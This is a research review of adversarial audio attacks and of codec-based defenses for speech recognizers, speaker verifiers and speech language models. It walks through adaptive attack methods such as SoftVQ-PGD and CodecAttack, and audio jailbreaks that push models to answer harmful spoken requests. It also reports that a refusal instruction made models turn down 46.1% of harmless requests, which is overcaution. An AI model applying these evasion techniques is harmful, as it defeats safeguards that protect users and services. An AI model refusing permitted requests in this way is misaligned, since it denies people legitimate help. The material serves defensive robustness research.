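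*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticizes defense research for focusing on small perturbations when real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. For example, an attacker who sends a file directly to an automated service may not care how it sounds. WaveGuard would let through a plain recording of a command, because the transcript would be the same before and after processing. Stopping that attack requires checking who is allowed to give commands.

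Speaker verification is different because the attacker cannot pass the check by speaking normally. When a bank's phone system verifies a caller automatically, nobody may be listening, so an extra 20 dB matters little to the attacker as long as the system accepts the recording.

A person who wants to get hateful speech past an upload filter falls somewhere in between, because the audience has to understand the words but may tolerate some noise. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing with perturbations below −45 dB. Even if a defense forced the uploader to make the perturbation 30 dB louder, it would still peak at less than a fifth of the level of the speech, and people could follow every word.

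## Does a neural codec protect a speech recognizer better than MP3 or Opus?

Neural codecs protect a speech recognizer much better than MP3 or Opus when the attacker ignores the codec. The evidence is far weaker for attackers who prepare for the codec, because the only direct comparison used a gradient that barely works against neural codecs.

That comparison comes from Prescott and colleagues, who released their study in March 2026 and later revised it. They first concluded that neural codecs keep their advantage under adaptive attack, but that conclusion no longer holds in the revised version, which adds a stronger attack.

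### The experiment

Prescott and colleagues passed audio through EnCodec, DAC or Mimi before it reached one of two recognizers, the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Wav2vec 2.0 learned to represent speech from unlabeled audio before training on transcripts. The team did not retrain the codecs or the recognizers. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Every attack was untargeted, ran for 100 steps and limited the change to each sample.

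Prescott and colleagues ran each neural codec with between 2 and 32 codebooks. Mimi produces far fewer frames a second than EnCodec or DAC, so the same number of codebooks gives it a much lower bitrate. To compare the neural codecs with MP3 and Opus, they therefore chose settings with similar bitrates. EnCodec and DAC used six codebooks (4.5 kbps) and Mimi used all 32 (4.4 kbps). They set Opus to a nominal 4.5 kbps and MP3 to 8 kbps, the lowest rate it allowed.

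### Attacks that ignore the codec

The table shows word error rates on 1,000 recordings when the attacker optimized against the recognizer alone and could change each sample by at most 0.001 of full scale. The last column gives STOI, an intelligibility measure that compares the processed audio with the clean recording and equals 1 when they match.

| Processing | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 | STOI (Whisper attack) |
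|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.00 |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% | 1.00 |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 0.84 |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 0.73 |
| Attack, then EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 0.92 |
| Attack, then DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 0.94 |
| Attack, then Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 0.96 |

The attack added about 33 percentage points to Whisper's error rate. The neural codecs removed between 82% and 89% of that increase, while MP3 and Opus removed just under 60%. The attack hurt wav2vec 2.0 much less, and on that model MP3 and Opus made transcripts of the attacked recordings worse than using no defense.

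After MP3 or Opus, the two recognizers made about the same number of errors, although the attack by itself had hurt Whisper far more. This suggests that the codecs caused most of the remaining errors by damaging the speech. The STOI scores support this. Both codecs ran well below the bitrates normally used for speech.

A defender has no reason to stay at 4.5 kbps. Opus at 16 kbps would damage the speech much less, though it would probably also keep more of the perturbation. The test therefore shows that neural codecs are the better choice at very low bitrates, which they are designed for. It doesn't show how well MP3 or Opus would protect a recognizer at the bitrate that works best for defense.

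### Is there a best number of codebooks?

With very few codebooks, a codec damages speech so much that the recognizer makes many errors even without an attack. As Prescott and colleagues added codebooks, error rates fell, then in several cases rose again because the codec had started to preserve more of the perturbation. In those cases, a middle number of codebooks gave the lowest error rate.

In a control experiment, random noise under the same limit replaced the perturbation. The error rate stayed close to the rate for clean speech at every depth, so the rise at greater depths comes from optimizing the perturbation.

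If there is a best setting, a bitrate probably describes it better than the six or eight codebooks this curve suggests. Mimi had the lowest error rate in the table above with all 32 of its codebooks in use, and together they carry slightly fewer bits a second than EnCodec's six. A bigger problem with relying on the curve is that it assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the codec.

### The evidence for the March conclusion

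The March conclusion was based on an adaptive attack, BPDA with EOT. The attack averages the loss over noisy copies of the recording and treats the whole codec as the identity function when computing gradients.

In the revised version, Prescott and colleagues report results for this attack on 500 recordings, with eight noisy copies at each step. The table shows Whisper's word error rates with the same codec settings as before. The first row is the ordinary attack on Whisper without a codec, measured on 1,000 recordings.

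| Processing | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 76.8% | 82.1% | 95.5% |
| MP3 | 59.2% | 104.7% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 21.9% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

Taken at face value, neural codecs seem to protect speech recognizers very well. With the perturbation limited to 0.01, DAC appears to cut Whisper's error rate from 82% to under 9%, even though the attacker knows DAC is in use.

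But the paper's own results show that something is wrong with the attack. In the March version, DAC's error rate at the same limit was 26.9% under the attack that ignored the codec. An attack that accounts for the codec should never do worse than one that ignores it, so the drop to 8.7% is a sign of a blocked gradient, like the one described earlier for EnCodec.

The March error rate of 26.9% covers 1,000 recordings and the revision's 8.7% covers 500, but this can't plausibly explain the gap. If the 500 were half of the original 1,000 and the two attacks were equally strong, the other half would need an error rate of about 45%. Two random halves would not differ that much, and the 95% interval around the 8.7% is only 1.2 points either way.

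Before settling on this attack, Prescott and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies, the amount of noise and the number of steps on 50 recordings, and saw the same trends each time. None of those changes affects the identity gradient, which is the most likely cause of the problem.

The identity gradient also makes the comparison with MP3 unfair. It suits MP3 well because MP3's encoder and decoder largely undo each other, apart from the rounding. At limits of 0.01 and 0.02, the adaptive attack on MP3 did more damage than the ordinary attack on Whisper with no codec. The MP3 row therefore shows results under a working attack, while the attack used for the three neural rows made little progress.

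Opus may be somewhere in between. The error rate with Opus was 19.2% when the attacker ignored the codec and changes to the audio were limited to 0.001, and only 21.9% when the attacker knew about it and could make changes five times as large. The misalignment in time that Chen, Zhao and colleagues described in speaker recognition may also be spoiling the identity gradient here, so Opus's advantage over MP3 in this table could also disappear under a better attack.

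### Following the codebook instead of ignoring it

SoftVQ-PGD, the attack added in the revised version, averages over a codebook's entries instead of picking the nearest. If r is the input to a codebook with entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the weight of entry j is

wⱼ(r) = exp( −‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ ) / Σₗ exp( −‖r − eₗ‖² / τ )

and the codebook's output becomes

Q̃(r) = Σⱼ wⱼ(r) · eⱼ

Entries close to r get most of the weight. The next codebook receives r − Q̃(r), as in ordinary RVQ. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor the nearest entry. As τ approaches zero, the nearest entry gets all the weight and the formula becomes the real codebook. Engineers use the same formula to train codecs. For example, *Differentiable Vector Quantization for Rate-Distortion Optimization of Generative Image Compression* (2026) uses it to estimate how many bits an image will need.

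For example, the earlier codebook with entries (0, 0) and (4, 2) returns (0, 0) for the frame (2.3, 0.3). At a temperature of 1, the attacker's soft version gives (0, 0) a weight of 0.60 and (4, 2) a weight of 0.40.

If the frame's first number rises by 0.01, the real output doesn't change, so its gradient is zero. With the identity, the first output number would rise by 0.01 and the second would stay the same. In the soft version, the weight shifts toward (4, 2), and the two output numbers rise by about 0.077 and 0.039. The real output would jump in the same 2-to-1 ratio if the frame crossed the boundary to (4, 2).

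Unlike the identity, the soft gradient therefore shows that the frame is near a boundary and that crossing it would change both numbers. The attacker can then work out whether crossing would help. If raising the first number would cause more recognition errors but raising the second would cause fewer, the soft gradient reflects the net effect.

The temperature can't be too low or too high. At 0.01, the weight of (4, 2) in this example would be around 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the gradient would vanish as it does with the real codebook. At 100, both entries would get nearly equal weight wherever the frame was, and the same change to the first number would move the output by less than 0.001. Prescott and colleagues started at a temperature of about 1 and lowered it steadily to 0.1 during the attack, so that the soft codec came to resemble the real one. They then scored the finished recordings with the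 real codec.

A term in the training loss may also help explain why the identity is good enough to train a codec but not to attack one. According to *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023), networks of this kind need a "commitment loss" for the straight-through estimator to be accurate. This loss keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook entries, so replacing the output with the nearest entry changes little. An attacker instead uses a small perturbation to push frames toward the boundaries between entries, so that the codec picks different codes.

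### What the stronger attack changed

SoftVQ-PGD generally produced the highest error rates of the three attacks at a limit of 0.005. The difference was large at shallow and middle depths, where the codecs had looked strongest. SoftVQ-PGD also needed less computation, running the codec and recognizer 100 times over 100 steps, compared with 800 times for BPDA with eight noisy copies.

The advantage of a middle depth largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. The error rate fell or leveled off as the number of codebooks grew in most combinations of codec and recognizer, though not in DAC with Whisper. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the U-shaped curve came from the attack they had used to measure it, and that no depth is inherently the most robust.

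This makes sense if two separate effects produced the original curve. Adding codebooks reduces the damage to speech, which lowers the error rate, but it also preserves more of a perturbation made without the codec in mind, which raises it. An attacker who optimizes through the codec can find a perturbation that survives with any number of codebooks. Against that attacker, adding codebooks only reduces the damage to speech, so the error rate falls.

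The attack may also have been weaker at greater depths. As a codec reproduces its input more faithfully, the defended system behaves more like the undefended one, which got 76.8% of words wrong at this limit. One might therefore expect errors to rise at the deepest settings if the attack were fully effective.

The fixed temperature schedule could explain why they often did not. Later codebooks encode smaller errors, so their entries lie closer together. A temperature that works for the first codebook may be far too high for the twentieth, which would return nearly the same average for any input. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sharpness can vary with the codec and the depth, and they do not present their results as the worst an attacker could do.

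An attacker could also strengthen SoftVQ-PGD by using the soft codec only on the backward pass, as BPDA does with its stand-in. SoftVQ-PGD uses the soft codec in both directions during optimization, so each step responds to a system slightly different from the one the defender runs. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the backward-only method to DAC's codebooks for a different purpose, training small additions to the codec. It chooses the codes normally on the forward pass and uses soft weights only for the gradient.

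So it is an open question whether neural codecs still beat MP3 and Opus against a capable attacker. Prescott and colleagues did not run a comparably tailored attack on MP3 or Opus, and they show the SoftVQ-PGD results only as curves. MP3 at 8 kbps gave Whisper little or no protection from an attacker who knew about it, so a neural codec could beat it without doing very well. But the wide margins in the BPDA results, such as 8.7% for DAC against 104.7% for MP3, reflect the quality of the attacker's gradient more than the strength of the codecs.

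### Other models and other attacks

Prescott and colleagues tested small recognizers on clean, read speech. Larger and newer recognizers can still be attacked. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) made perturbations that disrupt several speech encoders at once, then tested them on recognizers not used in the optimization. On English recordings, the perturbations raised the word error rate of VibeVoice-ASR from 1.4% to 103.9%. Resampling lowered it only to 55.8%, and rounding the samples only to 73.4%. Zhang, Mi and colleagues did not test re-encoding the audio with a neural codec before recognition.

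All of Prescott and colleagues' attacks were also untargeted. Making the recognizer output a chosen sentence despite a codec is harder than causing errors, because the attacker must get many codes right at once. A codec might therefore protect better against hidden commands than these results suggest, but testing this would require a targeted version of SoftVQ-PGD.

A limit on the change to each sample also does not cover attacks that rebuild the speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert a recording into WavLM's speech features, alter those features slightly, and turn them back into sound with a vocoder. The resulting waveform can differ from the original at every sample and still sound almost the same. Ten volunteers could not tell the original from the altered recording in 86% of pairs, and they got only 5.5% of words wrong when they transcribed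 the altered recordings.

The small version of Whisper got 75.4% of words wrong on those recordings. Defenses that work well against ordinary perturbations were much less effective against this attack. The table compares it with projected gradient descent. AudioPure is a defense that adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in steps.

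| Defense | Projected gradient descent | Altered speech features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 16.3% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 15.5% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 8.4% | 70.9% |

Liao and colleagues optimized their attack only against Whisper, so these defenses failed against an attack that wasn't designed to get past them. They didn't test a neural codec, but there is reason to think one would also do poorly. A neural codec is designed to preserve whatever resembles the speech in its training data, and a vocoder is designed to produce speech-like output. The attack may therefore contain very little that a codec would discard as noise.

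### Using a codec to detect attacks on speaker verification

A codec can also serve as a detector. The one that Chen and colleagues built in 2024 protects speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A verifier gives each recording a score for how closely it matches a stored sample of that person's voice. The detector computes this score before and after passing the recording through a neural codec, and flags the recording if the two scores differ by more than a threshold:

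| s(x) − s(C(x)) | > threshold

Chen and colleagues set the threshold using only genuine recordings, so a defender doesn't need to know what attacks to expect. They compared 15 versions of six codecs. DAC detected about 96% of attacks that changed each sample by at most 10, probably on a 16-bit scale, while flagging one genuine recording in a thousand. It detected 98% when the limit was 15 but only 83% when it was 5. Attacks with the limit of 5 were still strong enough to defeat the verifier, so an attacker could improve their chances of escaping detection by making smaller changes.

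DAC was much better at detecting attacks than at removing them from recordings. Removal is usually measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. Without an attack, passing the audio through DAC raised this rate only from 2.9% to 3.3%. With the attack at a limit of 10, DAC lowered it from 90.6% to 29.3%, which is still too high for a bank to use the verifier.

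Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the codec keeping essential information and discarding the perturbation as redundant. Their own comparison gives some reason to doubt this. A version of DAC with 32 codebooks, running at 24 kbps, caught as many attacks as one with 12 codebooks at 6 kbps. If the codec worked by discarding detail, the version that keeps four times as many bits should have done worse. The two versions also differ in sampling rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bitrate, but the result fits the idea that the perturbation is fragile and any codec error will disrupt it.

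EnCodec caught only 15% of attacks, perhaps because of the two-codebook setting rather than the codec itself. An EnCodec detector from an earlier study, which Chen and colleagues include for comparison, caught 91% at a limit of 15. That detector probably ran at a higher bitrate and so changed the scores of genuine recordings less.

None of these results involve an adaptive attacker. The attack optimized the verifier's score alone, without the codec or the threshold. An earlier detector that used a vocoder in the same way had left that test to future work, in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021). An impostor who knew about the codec would try to raise both scores together:

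maximize s(x + δ), while keeping | s(x + δ) − s(C(x + δ)) | below the threshold

This is close to the method Hussain and colleagues used to break their own detector, WaveGuard. SoftVQ-PGD now provides a usable gradient through DAC's codebooks. The threshold also leaves the attacker some margin, because it has to be loose enough to pass 999 of every 1,000 genuine recordings.

An attacker can also build the perturbation out of sounds that DAC can represent. Bhattacharya and colleagues do this with DAC's own decoder, and their attack made a different speaker verifier accept the attacker's chosen identity 99.8% of the time. Roh and colleagues use a similar method against speech language models. Bhattacharya and colleagues skipped DAC's codebooks when they made these recordings, so passing them through the full codec could still disturb the perturbation. Even so, the attack's success casts doubt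 on the view that DAC treats adversarial perturbations as redundant.

### Genuine speech that looks fake

Re-encoding speech with a neural codec can also cause errors in deepfake detectors, which try to tell real voices from synthetic ones. Many speech generators produce their sound with the same codec decoders, so a detector may learn to treat traces of a codec as a sign of fakery. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) found in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* that the detectors that did worst on compressed speech were generally those trained on codec-resynthesized audio as examples of fakes. One had an equal error rate of 1.0% on original recordings but averaged 51.2%, about the same as guessing, across seven neural codecs. Kim and colleagues compressed the genuine and fake recordings separately and found that, with DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates,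 the errors came mainly from genuine speech that the detectors took for fake. Changing the training labels helps only partly. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* that labeling resynthesized human speech as genuine usually made detectors better at accepting it, but with Mimi it also made them worse at catching fakes from a speech generator that uses Mimi. A system that runs a codec as a defense can avoid the problem by giving the deepfake detector the original recording, unless the caller's phone or app has already put the voice through a neural codec.

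## Does re-encoding the input protect a speech language model?

Sadasivan and colleagues found that re-encoding the audio with EnCodec almost completely stopped a targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio. Their attack did not account for the codec, though, and Roh and colleagues later built one that usually survived Opus and MP3 compression. They did not test it against EnCodec, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

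### EnCodec against an unprepared attacker

Sadasivan and colleagues wanted to make noise that an attacker could play near someone else's phone. They optimized a four-second clip, containing no speech, to make Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", as if the user had woken the assistant. To help the clip survive playback, they averaged the optimization over random time shifts, additive noise and the removal of frequency bands. They played the clip from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model, which output the phrase in all ten trials. When they optimized the clip without removing frequency bands, every trial failed.

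Next, they processed both the original file and the recording in three ways the optimization had not covered. The table shows how often the model still output the phrase.

| Processing | Original file | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% or 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25% to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
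| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped the attack without ruining the audio. At 12 kbps, listeners rated its output almost as highly as the original. The attack could withstand noise and missing frequencies, so EnCodec must have done more than disturb the clip slightly. One possible explanation is that the attack depends on the exact waveform of the noise in the clip, while a codec only has to produce noise that sounds similar.

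The evidence is limited, though. All these results are for one phrase and apparently one clip, and the ten trials are ten randomly sampled answers to the same audio, so the 50% at 24 kbps means five answers out of ten. Sadasivan and colleagues also did not report how re-encoding affected ordinary spoken requests.

They warn that an attacker who knew about these defenses could adapt to them, and their own work with time shifts supports this. A clip optimized without time shifts stopped working when shifted, but including shifts in the optimization made the attack work despite them.

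### A perturbation made of sounds that codecs keep

Roh and colleagues try to exploit what codecs preserve by altering audio in a neural codec's latent space, the range of frames its encoder can produce. Changing those frames slightly and decoding them gives a sound that the decoder can produce. Other codecs will probably keep much of that sound too, because they all use most of their bits for the same parts of the signal.

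CodecAttack optimizes a perturbation in EnCodec's latent space, before the codebooks. It uses expectation over transformation with Opus at randomly chosen bitrates, and the straight-through estimator for the gradient. The attack produces an ordinary sound file.

They tested it on Qwen2-Audio, Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5-Omni and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. The models were set up as a banking agent that takes spoken requests, a job interview screener, and two music classifiers, one for AI-generated tracks and one for copyright matches. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen text word for word. The table shows the results for two of the tasks.

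| Task and model | No codec | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 128 kbps | MP3, 128 kbps | AAC, 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 10% | 88% | 88% | 2% |
| Banking, Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 36% | 82% | 82% | 66% |
| Banking, Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 2% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Copyright, Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Copyright, Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 29% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
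| Copyright, Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 98% | 78% |

At 128 kbps, Opus and MP3 gave almost no protection, even though the attack optimization never included MP3. Opus at 16 kbps still blocked many of the attacks, so a defender who can accept a very low bitrate gets some benefit.

The paper's abstract reports that the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates, and presents this as the average across all tasks and models. The figure matches the average for Qwen2-Audio on the banking task alone, where the attack succeeded 80%, 86%, 88% and 88% of the time at 64, 96, 128 and 192 kbps. Across the other tasks and models, success at 64 kbps and above ranged from 17% to 100%. The lowest rates came from interviews in Mandarin, which the models judged under English instructions. Even without a codec, the attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded in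 only 29% of Mandarin interviews, compared with 92% of English ones.

A perturbation made for one of the three models did not work on the other two. An attacker therefore needs the target model's weights, or a good enough copy of the model, and has to repeat the optimization for each model.

### Did compression stop the waveform attack?

For comparison, Roh and colleagues built an attack that changes the waveform directly. They gave it the same training against Opus and the same loudness, and ran it on the banking task with Qwen2-Audio. Its success rate never exceeded 26%. They conclude that the latent space, not the training, makes an attack survive compression.

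The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their results, show each attack's success as a share of its success at 192 kbps.

| Opus bitrate | Latent attack | Waveform attack | Latent, share of 192 kbps result | Waveform, share of 192 kbps result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 11% | 8% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 18% | 50% | 69% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 57% | 62% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 91% | 92% |
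| 96 kbps | 86% | 22% | 98% | 85% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% | 100% | 100% |

The waveform attack probably succeeded only about a quarter of the time without a codec, though Roh and colleagues do not report that figure. Its success rate barely changes between 64 and 192 kbps. If Opus were removing the perturbation, the rate should rise with the bitrate, because the codec discards less. The latent attack succeeded 88% of the time with no codec and also at 128 and 192 kbps, so Opus at those rates does little to a perturbation this loud.

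The waveform attack survived Opus about as well as the latent attack did, when each is compared with its own best result. This comparison is rough, because 26% is only 13 of 50 recordings, and those may have been the easiest ones. But it agrees with another of the paper's measurements, in which Opus preserved the two perturbations equally well within any given frequency range.

Roh and colleagues also repeated the attack in the latent spaces of Mimi and DAC, using 19 music clips and Qwen2.5-Omni. Both versions succeeded only 37% of the time without compression. The Mimi version's success rate stayed about the same under Opus compression at 24 kbps and above, which they take as evidence that the attack survives compression. By the same reasoning, the waveform attack's flat results suggest that it also survives compression and was weak to begin with.

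Waveform attacks on Qwen2-Audio can be strong. When Sadasivan and colleagues fed their noise directly to the model, it worked in every trial, although they optimized for five times as many steps and there was no competing spoken request. Giving the waveform and latent attacks the same number of steps may have favored the latent attack, which had to optimize only 9,600 numbers per second of audio in EnCodec's latent space, compared with 24,000 waveform samples.

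But latent attacks are not always stronger. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared their attack in DAC's latent space with several waveform attacks on audio classifiers, with no compression involved. Against a speaker verifier, the latent attack produced the chosen identity 99.8% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best waveform attack. On one-second spoken commands, it succeeded 77.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% for a network trained to alter the waveform. The researchers did not match the attacks for loudness, so neither result isolates the effect of the latent space.

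Training the attack against the codec matters at low bitrates, where working in the latent space was not enough by itself. Roh and colleagues tested the latent attack on Qwen2-Audio in the task of detecting AI-generated music. When they left Opus out of the optimization, the attack succeeded every time with no codec but never through Opus at 16, 24 or 32 kbps. When they included Opus, it succeeded 17.5%, 40% and 60% of the time at those bitrates.

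### Which frequencies does an attack need?

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap between their two attacks to frequency. The latent attack put 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, while the waveform attack put 70.1% there. The latent attack's concentration at low frequencies comes largely from EnCodec's decoder, which turns even random latent changes mostly into sound at around 2 kHz, with about 92% of their energy below 4 kHz. Optimization then raised the share of energy below 400 Hz to 42%, compared with about 21% for random changes.

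This could explain why some attacks fail at very low bitrates, where codecs encode high frequencies poorly or drop them. It is a weaker explanation at 64 kbps and above, where the gap between the attacks was widest, because Opus still covers all the frequencies that Qwen2-Audio's encoder uses.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, studied which frequencies the AdvWave-P attack on Qwen2-Audio depends on. The attack adds a perturbation to a spoken harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. It worked on 76.7% of 520 requests, while the unaltered recordings drew harmful answers 0.8% of the time. The researchers divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time.

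Removing any one frequency band sharply reduced the attack's success. The success rate fell to 5.4% without the highest band, which starts at roughly 5.5 kHz, and to 24% without the lowest. Ranking the bands by how much their removal weakened the attack gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much of the perturbation's energy they contained, so the result doesn't mean that the attack is especially vulnerable at high frequencies. When Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them left a success rate between 7% and 16%.

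Making the whole perturbation quieter had almost no effect. When they reduced its total energy by as much as a single band contained, the attack still worked about 75% to 79% of the time. They caution that quieting the perturbation changes it much less than deleting a band does, but the results suggest that a codec could defeat an attack that wasn't designed to survive it by removing one part of the spectrum, even if most of the perturbation's energy gets through.

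An attacker who knows which frequencies will survive re-encoding can work around the loss of the others. In a small test on 20 requests, Chen and colleagues optimized new perturbations that could use only about half of the frequencies, chosen at random. These succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% with the whole spectrum available. An attack limited to the highest of the original eight bands succeeded 25% of the time. An attacker therefore seems to need a fair amount of the spectrum but no particular part of it, which would leave plenty of usable frequencies below a codec's cutoff.

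In the band-removal experiment, Chen and colleagues removed frequencies from the perturbation alone and left the speech intact. A defender could not do this, because a real filter has to act on the speech and perturbation mixed together.

### Why did AAC stop some of the attacks?

AAC almost completely blocked CodecAttack on the banking task for two of the three models, but most of the music attacks still worked. To explain this, Roh and colleagues measured how far AAC moved the output of a model's audio encoder, as a fraction of how far the attack had moved it. The fraction was between 0.10 and 0.14 for Qwen2-Audio on speech, where the attack failed, and about 0.09 or lower where the attack worked.

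On the banking task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni at 64 kbps, where the fraction was 0.093, and 2% of the time against Qwen2-Audio at 128 kbps, where it was 0.103. That difference in fractions is small to explain such a large difference in success. The fractions may not be comparable between models, but then a single threshold would not mean much.

The paper's explanation for music is also doubtful. Roh and colleagues suggest that strong bass raises AAC's masking threshold, so the codec preserves the part of the perturbation hidden beneath the bass. But a higher threshold normally lets the encoder round more coarsely, which would preserve less of it.

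AAC may block the attack through something other than lost detail. On the banking task, the attack on Qwen2-Audio did no better through AAC at 192 kbps than at 64 kbps, although it succeeded 90% of the time through MP3 at 192 kbps. The measured fraction also stayed the same from 96 to 192 kbps. This would make sense if the AAC encoder always changed the audio in some fixed way, such as by delaying it slightly or filtering it. An attacker could then include the same change in the optimization, as Sadasivan and colleagues did with time shifts. Roh and colleagues did not optimize against AAC, so AAC's success, like EnCodec's, was against an unprepared attacker.

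### How loud was the attack?

CodecAttack's perturbation is large. In the comparison with the waveform attack, both had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had about a quarter of the speech's energy, or half its amplitude. The projected gradient descent attack in the earlier speaker recognition tests was much quieter, with a ratio of 33 dB.

The words remained intelligible, with a STOI score of about 0.90 on the banking recordings. Sound quality was poor, with a PESQ score of about 1.7. PESQ is a standard estimate of how listeners would rate speech, on a scale from about 1 to 4.6. On the copyright task, the change to the music had, on average, as much energy as the music itself. Roh and colleagues say the altered music would not seem obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they do not report a listening test.

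Halving the limit on the latent perturbation made the attack quieter but less effective. The signal-to-noise ratio on the banking task rose to 8.5 dB and the PESQ score to 2.6. With no codec, this quieter attack succeeded 58% of the time on Qwen2-Audio, 30% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 6% on Audio Flamingo 3.

The distortion may not matter to someone calling an automated banking agent, but it could spoil a song that someone uploads for people to enjoy.

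### Would the attack survive EnCodec?

Roh and colleagues present CodecAttack as effective against codec defenses in general, and they cite Sadasivan and colleagues' EnCodec result as part of the motivation. But they tested the finished recordings only against Opus, MP3 and AAC compression. They used EnCodec without its codebooks to create the perturbation, and did not test the full defense of encoding a recording, quantizing it with RVQ and decoding it. The paper states that the perturbation survives re-encoding by neural codecs, but reports no experiment that shows this.

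EnCodec's encoder would probably recover something close to the altered frames, because its own decoder produced the sound. Most of the alteration might then survive re-encoding with all 32 codebooks, but perhaps not with only two. An attacker could prepare for re-encoding by optimizing through the codebooks as well, for example with the SoftVQ-PGD method that Prescott and colleagues used against speech recognizers.

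Roh and colleagues suggest using neural codecs to detect attacks instead, by rebuilding the audio with a codec whose design differs from the attacker's. They expect an adaptive attacker to weaken this defense too, and leave testing it to future work.

### Lossy processing as a tool for attackers

The survey of audio jailbreaks by Feng and colleagues tests two defenses, a guard model that screens the audio and an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. It does not test a codec or any other lossy step as a defense. Lossy processing appears in the attacks instead.

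In one attack, the attacker makes 20 versions of a spoken harmful request and succeeds if any of them draws a harmful answer. One version is unmodified. The others combine random changes to speed, pitch, loudness, noise, echo and silence, and many are also resampled or passed through low-bitrate MP3 or Opus. None of these changes uses gradients. Across ten models, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the unmodified recording alone. Success rose from 22% to 62% on Audio Flamingo 3, but only from 0% to 1% on Qwen3-Omni.

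Much of the increase may come from having 20 chances, and the experiment does not separate the codecs' effect from that of the other changes. The result is still a reason for caution, because models learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from text or ordinary recordings, and processed speech may be different enough to weaken that behavior. A developer who re-encodes all incoming audio should check that the model still refuses harmful requests made in plain speech.

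The refusal instruction reduced this attack's success rate to 2.2%, while the guard model reduced it only to 18.9%. But the instruction also made the models refuse 46.1% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%. A codec would not cause refusals directly as long as the speech stays clear, which is one advantage of processing the signal.

### Adding noise and repairing activations

Other defenses for speech language models also try to disrupt the perturbation without retraining the model. SpeechGuard (Peri and colleagues, 2024) adds random white noise to the incoming waveform. As in speaker recognition, an attacker can prepare for this by averaging over many draws of the noise. According to *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), the noise also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

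Djanibekov and colleagues instead change what happens inside the model. Their attack made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79% of spoken harmful requests and LLaMA-Omni with 92%, while random noise had no such effect on either model. They reasoned that the attack works mainly through a small set of neurons that are very sensitive to noise. To find them, they compared each neuron's activation, or output value, on clean and attacked versions of the same recording and selected the neurons whose activations changed most, trying shares from 0.1% to 20%.

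Activation patching replaces the values of selected neurons with the values they would have had on clean audio. A deployed system does not have the clean recording, so it runs a denoiser on the input and uses the resulting activations. The rest of the model still processes the original sound. This could preserve more of the speech than re-encoding everything, because errors from the denoiser affect only the selected neurons. Djanibekov and colleagues report robustness of up to 99% with a negligible effect on the model's usefulness.

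The method still depends on how well the denoiser removes the perturbation. Djanibekov and colleagues cite a denoising algorithm from the developer of the software that Sadasivan and colleagues tested. With that software at full strength, the original "Hey Qwen" file still worked 70% of the time. That clip was pure noise, so the denoiser may do better when there is speech to separate from the noise. The attack that Djanibekov and colleagues describe also optimizes against the model without the defense. An attacker who knew about the patching could include the denoiser and the replaced neurons in the optimization, much as Roh and colleagues included Opus.

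## Does a speech language model's own tokenizer act as a defense?

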